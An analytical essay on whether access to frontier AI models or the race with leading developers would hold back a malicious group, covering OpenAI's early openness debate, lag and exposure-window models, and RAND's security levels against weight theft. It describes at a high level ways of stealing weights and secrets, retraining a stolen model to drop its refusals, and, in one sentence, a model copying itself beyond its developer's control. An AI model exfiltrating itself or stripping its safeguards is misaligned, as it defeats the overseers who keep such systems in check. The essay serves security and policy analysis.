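# What would stop a malicious group from gaining catastrophic AI capability: access to frontier models or the race with leading developers

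## What the question asks and where it came from

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence means deliberately using an AI system to harm people on a very large scale, for example by designing a pathogen, attacking the computers that run a power grid or, in the most extreme scenarios, seizing control of the world. Discussions of it tend to start from an imagined hostile group that has no government behind it and wants the most dangerous AI it can get. The question is what would stop such a group from getting it.

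One possible answer is access. A few companies build the most capable systems and keep many of them on their own machines, so the group has to steal a system, trick its way into using one, or wait for somebody to publish one. Another possible answer is the race with leading developers. Even a group with a good system may be behind developers who have more money and hardware, and whose better systems help protect everyone else. Publishing a powerful system is a grave step if access is what holds the group back, but it may be harmless or even useful if the race does. In 2015 the founders of OpenAI, then a new research laboratory, argued that it was useful. The answer also depends on what the group wants to do, since some harms need only a model of a certain ability (fixed-level harm) while others need a model better than everyone else's (lead-dependent harm).

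### The parts of an AI system

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI trained a program to play one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a competitive video game, and on 11 August the program beat the world's best human players. Internal emails that OpenAI (2024) released during a lawsuit describe some of the work behind the program.

The program's weights stored what it had learned. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the program does in each situation. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a model. The training code is the software that uses data and computing power to produce the weights, in this case by having the program play against itself and adjusting the weights towards whatever won. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. For instance, OpenAI's engineers found that opponents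 could beat an early version by playing weirdly, and they set about working out why. Such knowledge is recorded in code and documents, but people also remember it and take it with them when they change jobs.

Building a model takes training compute, and running it takes inference compute. In June 2017, every Dota experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, although the networks were extremely small. Running one copy for one match takes far less compute than training did, but thousands of copies running all day would together use a lot.

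A visitor who plays against the program at a terminal is using a closed model, because OpenAI keeps the weights and offers only a service, which it can monitor or switch off. If OpenAI had posted the weights for download, the program would have been an open-weight model, and nobody could have recalled it. Developers today release large general-purpose models in both ways. A visitor might also record thousands of matches and train a second program to make the same moves. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

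A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so it loses the label as better ones appear. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and a particular group having it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with ordinary public sources alone. For a Dota player, it is how much more the program's advice helps than the strategy guides do. An access control is any measure that limits who can obtain, use or modify a model or the hardware it needs.

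### Who the hostile group might be

"Malicious group" covers people with very different means. A lone individual may have the intent but lacks labour and expertise, which a capable model could supply. Criminal groups often have money and hacking skill, but most want to survive and make a profit, and a catastrophe would threaten both. Terrorist organisations may be willing to kill on a large scale but lack the engineers to do it. A well-funded cult is in some ways more worrying because it can pay for equipment, keep trained scientists at work for years and count on its members not to talk. Insiders, who work for a developer or one of its suppliers, are already past security barriers that outsiders have to break through, and they may act alone or for any of the other groups.

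Unlike a smaller group, a government can build its own data centres in the open, order a domestic company to hand over its weights, or have an intelligence service target a foreign company for as long as it takes. It also has territory and leaders that other governments can threaten in return, which gives them a way to deter it. In July 2017 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, in a message OpenAI later published, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Security that would stop a criminal group might not stop a state making that kind of effort. States matter here mainly as a contrast, or where a smaller group could use their means, for example through a sponsor or a leaked hacking tool.

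### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

The first well-known public argument about this question came with OpenAI's launch in December 2015. *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (Levy, 2015) reported that the new non-profit, funded by Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others, vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free. Levy also interviewed Musk and his co-chair, Sam Altman. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would be open source and usable by everyone. Levy asked whether they would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used it. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted this exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*.

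Altman answered that humans already protect themselves against Dr. Evil, because most people are good and together they can contain the rest. In the same way, he thought, "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He worried instead about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

The analogy holds only if nobody gets far ahead, since many weak AIs may be unable to stop a strong one. Most of the people running AIs also have to be decent and willing to use computing power for defence. Defenders have to be quick as well, because there is an exposure window between the day a group gains a dangerous capability and the day defenders are ready for it. Ordinary society copes with violent people partly because one person can do only so much damage before others arrive. Altman's answer didn't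 address a weapon that kills thousands of people in an afternoon, which would leave no time for others to respond, however many well-meaning AIs there were.

He had been more cautious in private. On 20 November 2015 he wrote to Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI has since published the email. He was therefore planning an access control weeks before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

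Alexander thought Levy should have asked about someone other than Dr. Evil. If Dr. Evil could really use a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, then somebody must have worked out how to control one, and Alexander considered that better news than anyone had a right to expect. On Slate Star Codex he described a race between two other people. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that, and in a fair race he wins because skipping the safety work saves years. People had hoped that Dr. Good would have an unfair advantage because all the best researchers would be on his side. But if Dr. Good discovers the basic principles and posts them on the internet before building anything, Dr. Amoral can download them and run an AI on his supercomputer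 right away, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

The argument rests on a belief about speed and a belief about control. The first is that there may be a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in what AI can do. Alexander imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. His evidence came mostly from evolution, which took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, while hominids then needed only some tens of thousands of years to reach nuclear weapons. He concluded that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice fall within a narrow band, which AI researchers might cross by adding a zero to the number of simulated neurons. This analogy gives some reason to think the band is narrow, but very little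 reason to think developers would cross it in a month rather than ten years, and the case against publishing depends a good deal on how quickly they would cross it.

The belief about control starts from the programmers' complaint that computers do what you tell them, not what you meant. After years of refinement, Google Maps still occasionally directed people to drive off a cliff, but Google could patch it. A system more capable than its makers might prevent them from patching it. Tests on a system about as intelligent as a cow also wouldn't reveal much about how its superhuman successor would behave, if the path between them was short.

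Alexander accepted that without these two conditions OpenAI had a point. If AI develops slowly and stays easy to control, then what matters is who owns it, and spreading it around makes sense. But he doubted that concentrated ownership was so dangerous. He expected a government to notice a company becoming powerful enough to rival it, and to break it up or regulate it. He considered even Google taking over the world far less serious than the likely destruction of the human race.

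Alexander discusses Dr. Evil in one short passage, which is the part of the essay that matters most for a malicious group. If an AI could go from nothing to overpowering the US military in a very short time while still obeying its owner, he wrote, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil", and it would be wrong to give him all the research. So a sudden jump would undo Altman's answer even if there were no control problem, though the danger would then come from somebody who means harm rather than from anyone careless.

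The weakest step in the story is the switch, because it assumes that Dr. Amoral copies the plans instantly and already owns a supercomputer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) pointed out that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after sharing it. He was writing about commercial incentives, but the point carries over. The outcome therefore depends on whether Dr. Good's testing takes longer than Dr. Amoral's lag. Publishing the plans shortens the lag, possibly by a lot, but not to zero.

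### Sutskever's reply

Alexander's essay appeared on 17 December 2015 and reached OpenAI's founders through Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk a link to it, said that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), which reproduces the thread from the court case Musk v. Altman, shows that Musk passed the message on and that Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day.

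In his reply, Sutskever restated the worry that if AI advanced in a sudden jump and making it safe took extra work, a laboratory that had published everything would have made it easier for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build AI without that work. He then largely conceded the point, writing that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

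It was a quick note to colleagues and shouldn't be read too closely. Still, Sutskever did not repeat Altman's public defence, that many AIs would contain the bad one, and the only reason he gave for openness was hiring. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024, as evidence that Musk, who was suing the company, had understood that the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do). In the body of its post, the company quoted neither the reasoning about a hard takeoff nor the remark about recruitment.

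A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, also objected to the race itself. It argued that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and time to check its work, whereas a close competitor gives both laboratories a reason to rush. It added that published results help unknown organisations that may care less about safety than either laboratory. One reader replied that he worried most about states or criminal organisations building a dangerous superintelligence on purpose, in an arms race with researchers working on AI-powered defences. He didn't argue for this scenario at length, but it makes Altman's picture much less reassuring, because the good AIs may arrive too late.

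The unscrupulous person in Sutskever's email could be either Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral. The email also spells out a condition that Alexander had granted in passing, access to an overwhelming amount of hardware. OpenAI's view of how much hardware mattered changed fast. In February 2016, according to emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he wrote that the minimum cluster needed to be competitive had grown 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000. Publishing ideas gives a hostile group most of what it lacks if ideas are scarce, but if hardware is scarce, the group can read every paper and still be unable to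 build the system.

That reasoning applies to plans, which were mostly what people in 2015 and 2016 meant by openness. Bostrom divided openness into openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, but feared that openness about code and science could make the race so close that any developer who accepted a delay for safety would lose. His list doesn't include trained weights. A group that steals or downloads weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, not to train it, so a shortage of hardware is a much smaller obstacle for that group than for one that has only published plans.

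## When being behind the frontier matters and when it does not

A group that downloads a model's weights is usually behind the leading developers, who already have a better model or are training one. How much this matters depends on what the group wants the model for. If it wants help engineering smallpox in a garage, a model that is good enough to give that help remains good enough even when better models exist elsewhere. If it wants to seize control of the world, the main obstacle is that others have better models and can use them to resist. Whether access or the race is the bigger barrier therefore depends on the harm in question.

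*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, describes both kinds of harm. In its examples of fixed-level harm, terrorists use AI to build a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. The paper also describes how a state could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for instance because its AI can locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, and it compares sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. This harm is lead-dependent, since the advantage disappears if the other side has the same capability. The paper is discussing states there, but a smaller group would need a lead just as much and would have far fewer resources to build one.

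### What counts as a bottleneck

The bottleneck is the step that, if made easier, would most increase the group's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of getting a suitable model, a 90% chance of running it and a 2% chance of turning its advice into a working weapon. If the steps are independent, the group has a 0.9% chance of completing all three. Giving it the model would raise that to 1.8%, while guaranteeing the last step would raise it to 45%, so turning the advice into a weapon is the bottleneck.

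This plan would still fail if the group had no way to get the model, because every step is necessary. The bottleneck is the step where help most improves the group's chances, but defenders may be able to intervene at other steps too. If the group can download an equivalent model, making theft easier adds almost nothing to its chances. The steps may also be linked, because a good enough model could help with the weapon as well.

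### A model of lag and exposure

The next model is also only an illustration. Let F(t) be the capability of the best AI model at time t, and suppose that it keeps rising. A group L months behind the leaders has capability F(t − L) at time t.

Fixed-level harm requires a set level of capability, H. If the frontier reaches H in January and the group is four months behind, the group reaches H in May. Being behind only delays the group by four months, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

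Lead-dependent harm requires capability above the frontier, F(t). While the frontier is rising, a copy that lags by L has capability F(t − L), which is always below F(t), so even a recent copy is not enough. The group would have to copy a model and then improve it faster than the leaders improve theirs. If it started four months behind and progressed 1.5 times as fast as the leaders, it would need eight months just to catch up, assuming the leaders neither sped up nor interfered.

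Defenders need d months after the frontier reaches H to prepare, so the exposure window is max(0, d − L). With d at ten months and L at four, the group has the capability from May and the defences arrive in November, which leaves a window of six months. Raising L to nine months cuts the window to one month, as does cutting d to five months while L stays at four. In this model, a month of delay and a month of faster defence shorten the window equally. But if nobody is building a defence, d is infinite and a longer lag only postpones the harm.

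*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses mainly on defenders. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread, and recommends it partly because limiting the spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The model assumes that laggards eventually gain a capability, but that the frontier has moved on by then. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how rising compute efficiency can cause both. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation to achieve a given result. This lowers the cost of any fixed level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect). It also means the same budget buys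 a better model than before (the performance effect).

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with only $5 to spend therefore had to wait four years, a delay referred to here as a lag. By then, someone still spending $1,000 could train a better classifier, if a better one was possible. The largest developers have also raised their budgets, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and that of its successor, GPT-4, at up to $100 million in 2023.

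This argument is about groups that train their own models. Pilz and colleagues recognise that others may steal weights or download published ones, and how far those groups lag behind the frontier then depends much more on developers' security and release decisions than on the groups' budgets.

They also describe a case in which the leaders lose their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. When a field reaches such a ceiling, the frontier F(t) flattens, and a group several months behind has a model about as useful as the best one. The group still can't exceed the frontier by copying, but the defenders no longer have better models to protect themselves with. They still have an advantage in quantity, because a company with large data centres can run many more copies of a model than a small group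 can.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, imagined the lag nearly vanishing for everybody. In this short note for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, she asked when a very large number of people might be able to build dangerous AGI before anyone could build a safe one. She gave four conditions that would make it likelier:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
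- Software limits progress more than computing power does.
- The computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
- Organisations can't keep their software secret for long, whether because their security is bad or because somebody extorts the information from their researchers.

She based this on machine learning in 2020, when small teams were reproducing large organisations' impressive results soon afterwards and with far fewer resources. The rise in training budgets counts against the second condition, at least for building a leading model, but much less so once someone else has paid for the training and the weights are available. Bergal also mentioned a variant in which safe AGI comes first but gives its owners too little defensive advantage to stop an unsafe one built soon afterwards, which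 is a case where d exceeds L.

### When a small group could get in front

Bostrom considered how openness affects who wins a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the frontier. If hardware is the bottleneck, influence goes roughly to those who already have money and power. If software is the bottleneck, one last idea might be enough to win, and a small group could have it.

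He supports this with a deliberately simple calculation. It assumes that each key idea arrives independently at a rate r per researcher per year, and that building the AI takes k of them. In y years, a lone researcher finds any particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k with probability p^k. A group of n researchers finds each idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), so it is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

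Suppose an idea takes one researcher ten years to find on average. In one year, a lone researcher has about a 9.5% chance of finding it, and a team of ten has about a 63% chance. If five such ideas are missing, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to find them all that year. If the first four are public, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to find the last one. Open publication removes nearly all of the advantage the team had when everything had to be discovered in-house, though the lone researcher still probably fails.

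Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out the computing power needed to test ideas, and its researchers work for a year without learning from one another's failures. But it does show that a group that starts behind might cause harm that depends on having a lead if hardware is plentiful and a single missing insight would produce a large jump in capability. Copying the best current AI model would only put the group in a position to search for that insight.

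### The time to prepare

For harm that requires only a fixed level of capability, the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide spread matters more than a group's distance from the frontier. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and making models refuse harmful requests. Toner accepts that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic and that society isn't ready for one, but she objects to treating denying access indefinitely as the goal.

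She separates policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. A government can hope to control who trains the most advanced models because it can feasibly track a few enormous training clusters. Keeping a fixed capability away from everyone gets harder every year because, in her account, what once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

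The nuclear regime has had an easier task than an AI equivalent would. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that made the rules at least somewhat enforceable, though the effort still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Advanced chips may be a comparable bottleneck for training a frontier model, but probably not for running a small model that has already been published.

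Toner still wants some delay. She approves of companies keeping their newest models private while openly available equivalents follow months or years later, which means a larger L in the model. She also wants defenders to start earlier, using better forecasts and trials of how much AI models help people make bioweapons. If defenders begin work three months before the frontier reaches H, d falls from ten months to seven. Bostrom argues similarly for openness about capabilities, because outsiders who know what is coming can prepare without seeing any code.

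Her suggestions for using the time include helping the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks faster, and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents them as a non-specialist's sketch. Several don't involve AI, so defenders can start on them without waiting for access to the newest model.

I think Toner is right that a fixed capability can't stay scarce for long if its cost keeps falling this fast. But the delay can still matter. In the example above, five extra months removed most of the exposure window, provided the defenders were at work.

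### Where the model is too simple

Large developers may not build defences on their own, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments might have to pay for them, and some defences would need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks. Just Security describes Glasswing, through which the developer Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model, as an attempt to give defenders a head start over malicious hackers. But finding flaws early helps only if somebody fixes them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) lists slow and bureaucratic patching, old custom-built code and heavy reliance on people among the weaknesses that attackers will exploit. Even organisations with strong reasons to adopt AI for defence often do so later than attackers, according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025).

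Cyberattacks also fit the fixed-level category less neatly than the garage virus does. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses when an attacker and a defender each receive a new AI model. The attacker has to find a software flaw, write an exploit and strike, or can work backwards from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. A more capable model raises the chance of completing every stage except shipping, which always succeeds, and installation, whose pace doesn't depend on the model.

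A more capable model doesn't help the defender if the attacker gets it at the same time, because the attacker still has the shorter path. It does help if the defender gets it first, because the attacker is a generation behind in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

In the game, harm depends on the gap between attacker and defender, so an attacker doesn't need to beat the frontier to cause it. A criminal group with last year's model may be well behind the leading developers but still well ahead of a hospital that hasn't updated its computers. I'd put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size, because the capability estimates came from a panel of language models standing in for experts. The benefit of the defender's head start also assumes that the attacker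 doesn't steal or find an equivalent during that time.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption and treats both the time to find a substitute and the time defenders take to deploy protection as random. Suppose each event has a constant chance of happening each month until it happens, the averages are those in the earlier example, and no public release intervenes. The chance that defenders are ready first is then L/(L + d), which is 29% for a four-month average lag and a ten-month average deployment time. Increasing the average lag to nine months raises that chance to 47% and shortens the average exposure window, counted as zero when defenders are first, from about 7.1 months to 5.3. With fixed dates, the same change shortened the window from six months to one.

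So simple subtraction overstates the benefit of extra delay when nobody knows how long the delay will last. Assuming constant monthly odds spreads the outcomes very widely, and real cases may lie between that result and the simple subtraction. Commey gives a harsher example in which defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A year of exclusive access then gives the defenders about an 11% chance of finishing first, and extending it forever hardly improves their odds.

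L also varies between groups. A well-funded group may steal or copy a model before a volunteer who maintains important software can get legitimate access, in which case restriction holds back the volunteer more. Restriction can also hold back attackers more. If attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months, Commey calculates that open release adds 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders after a year. People who would misuse a model casually and have no other way to get one gain almost the full benefit of a release.

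Some harms may favour the attacker however good the defenders' models are. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against. In such a world somebody eventually releases it, and the chance of avoiding that falls as more independent groups have the technology. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable protein model would easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Here d may be very long or infinite, and denying access matters more than it does when a patch is coming. It can be hard to tell in advance which case applies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), work on defensive AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders unpredictably, since a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

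A sudden jump in capability of the kind Alexander feared would change both L and d. If AI sped up attackers and defenders equally, so that L fell from four months to two and d from ten to five, the window would shrink from six months to three. But AI can't speed up every part of a defence equally, because hospitals still have to install patches and factories still have to make vaccines. If L fell to one month but d only to eight, the window would grow to seven months. Defenders might also face several new dangers at once with the same engineers and budgets. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which that happens within a few years.

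She raises another possibility that is worse for access controls, which is that someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. If the technique became public, a group holding one of those models could reach H almost as soon as the leaders did. With its lag near zero and d at ten months, the window would last nearly ten months, and restricting access to the newest weights wouldn't shorten it.

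## Stealing weights and training code

A malicious group could try to steal a model's weights, its training code, or the unpublished methods behind both, rather than wait for someone to publish a model. A small group could use stolen weights quickly, but it would struggle to use most of the code and methods.

### What a thief gains

A group that steals a model's weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about building a model. Training Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The thief still has to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but the weights may themselves reveal it.

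RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words. The estimate probably assumes busy, efficient data centres, so a group in hiding would pay more, but still far less than the cost of training. The developer could not supervise the group or suspend its account, and the group could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

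A thief can learn much less from weights about how to build the next model. Weights don't include the training data, the order in which the developer did things, or the experiments that failed. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might learn some of the developer's secrets by asking the model. Otherwise the thief has only a copy of the model, which is enough for harm that requires a fixed level of capability but not for harm that depends on having a lead.

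Algorithmic secrets have the opposite strengths. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, extends the RAND study to these secrets and points out that a thief can apply a better training method to successive generations of models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. Somebody who had stolen this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

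Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to somebody with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. They also report that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years of such progress would cut the cost to an eighth, so a group that stole two years' worth of methods might build an $80 million model for $10 million, if it also had the staff. That would save a rival company a lot of money, but it wouldn't help a group with $1 million and no machine-learning engineers.

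Training code falls somewhere in between. It contains working implementations of the methods, but a developer's code may run to tens of thousands of lines, and the thief would have to adapt it to different machines without help from the people who wrote it.

However, some secret methods for improving a model after its main training, or for getting better answers from it while it runs, require very little hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these deserve particular attention because a small team, or even one person, could apply them to a published model. This is a version of Toner's worry that a technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. A group whose open-weight model is nearly good enough for its purposes might gain more from one well-chosen method than from a large amount of training code.

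### Why anyone would steal a model

Most of the reasons for stealing weights don't apply to a group that wants to cause a catastrophe. A thief could sell access to the model over the internet, but would be competing with a developer that has far more hardware and lower costs. If the developer hadn't released the model yet, it could respond by releasing it. A thief could instead sell the weights to a government. A government might also steal an unreleased model for its own researchers, hoping to speed up their work on AI. A hacker who believes that all AI should be open might publish the weights. Some researchers also worry that a model could copy itself, without a human thief, to machines that its developer doesn't control.

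A malicious group's motive for stealing a capable model would be to run it without safeguards. Thieves with other motives matter too, because a group that could never break into a leading developer might buy a stolen copy or download one that a hacker published. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, since publishing it would harm its diplomatic relations and give its enemies the same capability. Criminals who steal for money have less reason to care who the buyer is.

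A stolen model's value depends on how soon an equivalent will be available for free. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a buyer may prefer to wait, and a thief may decide that the theft isn't worth the risk. The developer would probably tighten its security after discovering a theft, so a thief who expects only one chance may wait for a better model.

In the previous section's example, defenders needed ten months to prepare and the group was four months behind, which left an exposure window of six months. If those four months are the wait for an open-weight equivalent, stealing the model on the day it reaches the dangerous capability adds four months to the window. If the open-weight equivalent instead takes a year, the defenders finish before it arrives, so there is no window without a theft, and a theft creates one of ten months. Guarding weights therefore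 gains defenders the most time when published models are far behind, and even perfect security gains them little if another developer soon publishes an equivalent.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people about how someone might steal weights and what would stop them. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The others were government security specialists, security experts from industry, former employees of AI developers and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched academic papers, security reports and news coverage for real attacks.

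They arrived at 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, or finding a less protected copy of the same file. Some involve a supplier whose equipment or code the developer trusts. Others happen in the physical world, from bribing an employee to an armed break-in. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation. To include an attack, they required evidence that it had worked against a real system, testimony from several experts that it had, or agreement among most of those who commented that it was likely to work soon. Most of the 38 had worked somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI company.

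The experts then helped estimate which attackers could carry out each attack. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, money and prior access behind an operation, and defined five security levels to match. A level 3 system, for instance, should be able to stop most attacks by attackers of class 3 or below.

| Security level | What it should stop | Rough upper limit of such an attack | Who might attempt it |
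|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers, or skilled groups that aren't trying very hard |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but valuable access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
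| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million and the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A handful of operations by the strongest states |

Level 3 matters most for a malicious group without government backing. Levels 4 and 5 mainly concern states, which can intercept communications, give their agents legal protection and reuse tools that took decades to develop. The main text of the RAND study lists eight of the 38 attacks as probably feasible only for attacker classes 4 and 5, while its summary gives the number as about a dozen. On either count, most of the attacks are feasible for at least some non-state attackers.

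The classes describe what an operation can do, though, not who is behind it. A wealthy cult could spend much more than $1 million on stealing a model. It would still lack an intelligence service's access to phone networks and stock of undisclosed software flaws, so it would probably fall between classes 3 and 4. A group with very little money could reach class 3 if one of its members already worked for the developer.

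"Feasible" is also a fairly weak word here. The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5, assuming the target was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them. A leading developer should be a harder target, and a thief normally has to combine several attacks.

The scores also describe a single operation, so the danger is greater if many groups try. If twenty groups each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. But a developer that noticed the first few attempts would fix the weaknesses they exposed, lowering the later groups' chances.

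The study's experts disagreed about states. Some thought that level 3 measures would be enough even against them, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest governments. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker classes of attacker, which makes the study more useful here because those classes include nearly every group under discussion. But the scores date from 2024, before models became very good at finding software flaws. A model that finds flaws as well as Mythos did in Firefox could help a small group attack a developer, so some of the scores for weaker attackers are probably now too low.

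### What each level demands

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Employees need secure passwords and a second form of identification, and the company must install updates promptly and keep weights on guarded servers and off laptops. Experts largely agreed on this list. These measures don't protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2.

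At level 3 the company has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows something it doesn't. It lets fewer people use the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Staff watch for unusual behaviour, a hired team tries to break in, and two independent layers of security protect the weights in case one fails. Some experts thought that only a few tens of people should have authorised access. Others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. It would lock out researchers who are trying to improve the model.

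Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND mentions the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. A developer with excellent defences around its data centre could still have its weights stolen from a forgotten second copy.

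Level 4 requires four independent layers of security and level 5 requires eight. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 or feasibly protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. Some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. But RAND thought developers could adopt most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, authorising fewer people to access them and running programmes against insider threats. No frontier developer had fully done so at the time.

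Developers have since made commitments that partly follow this scheme. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which include security measures meant to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and most insiders from stealing weights. That is roughly RAND's third class, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security at about RAND's level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. I find this order odd if the concern is terrorism, because level 2 isn't designed to stop well-resourced terrorist groups or employees, who are among the most likely to steal a model that helps people make weapons.

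These are also companies' descriptions of their own goals, and an outsider can't easily check whether a developer has found every copy of its weights.

Secrets are harder to guard than weights at every level. A company can forbid anyone to keep weights on a laptop, but its researchers have to read code, write documents and talk to one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 ways of stealing secrets. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or former employees who know too much. They worried most about people, including employees who unintentionally reveal secrets in conversation or at conferences.

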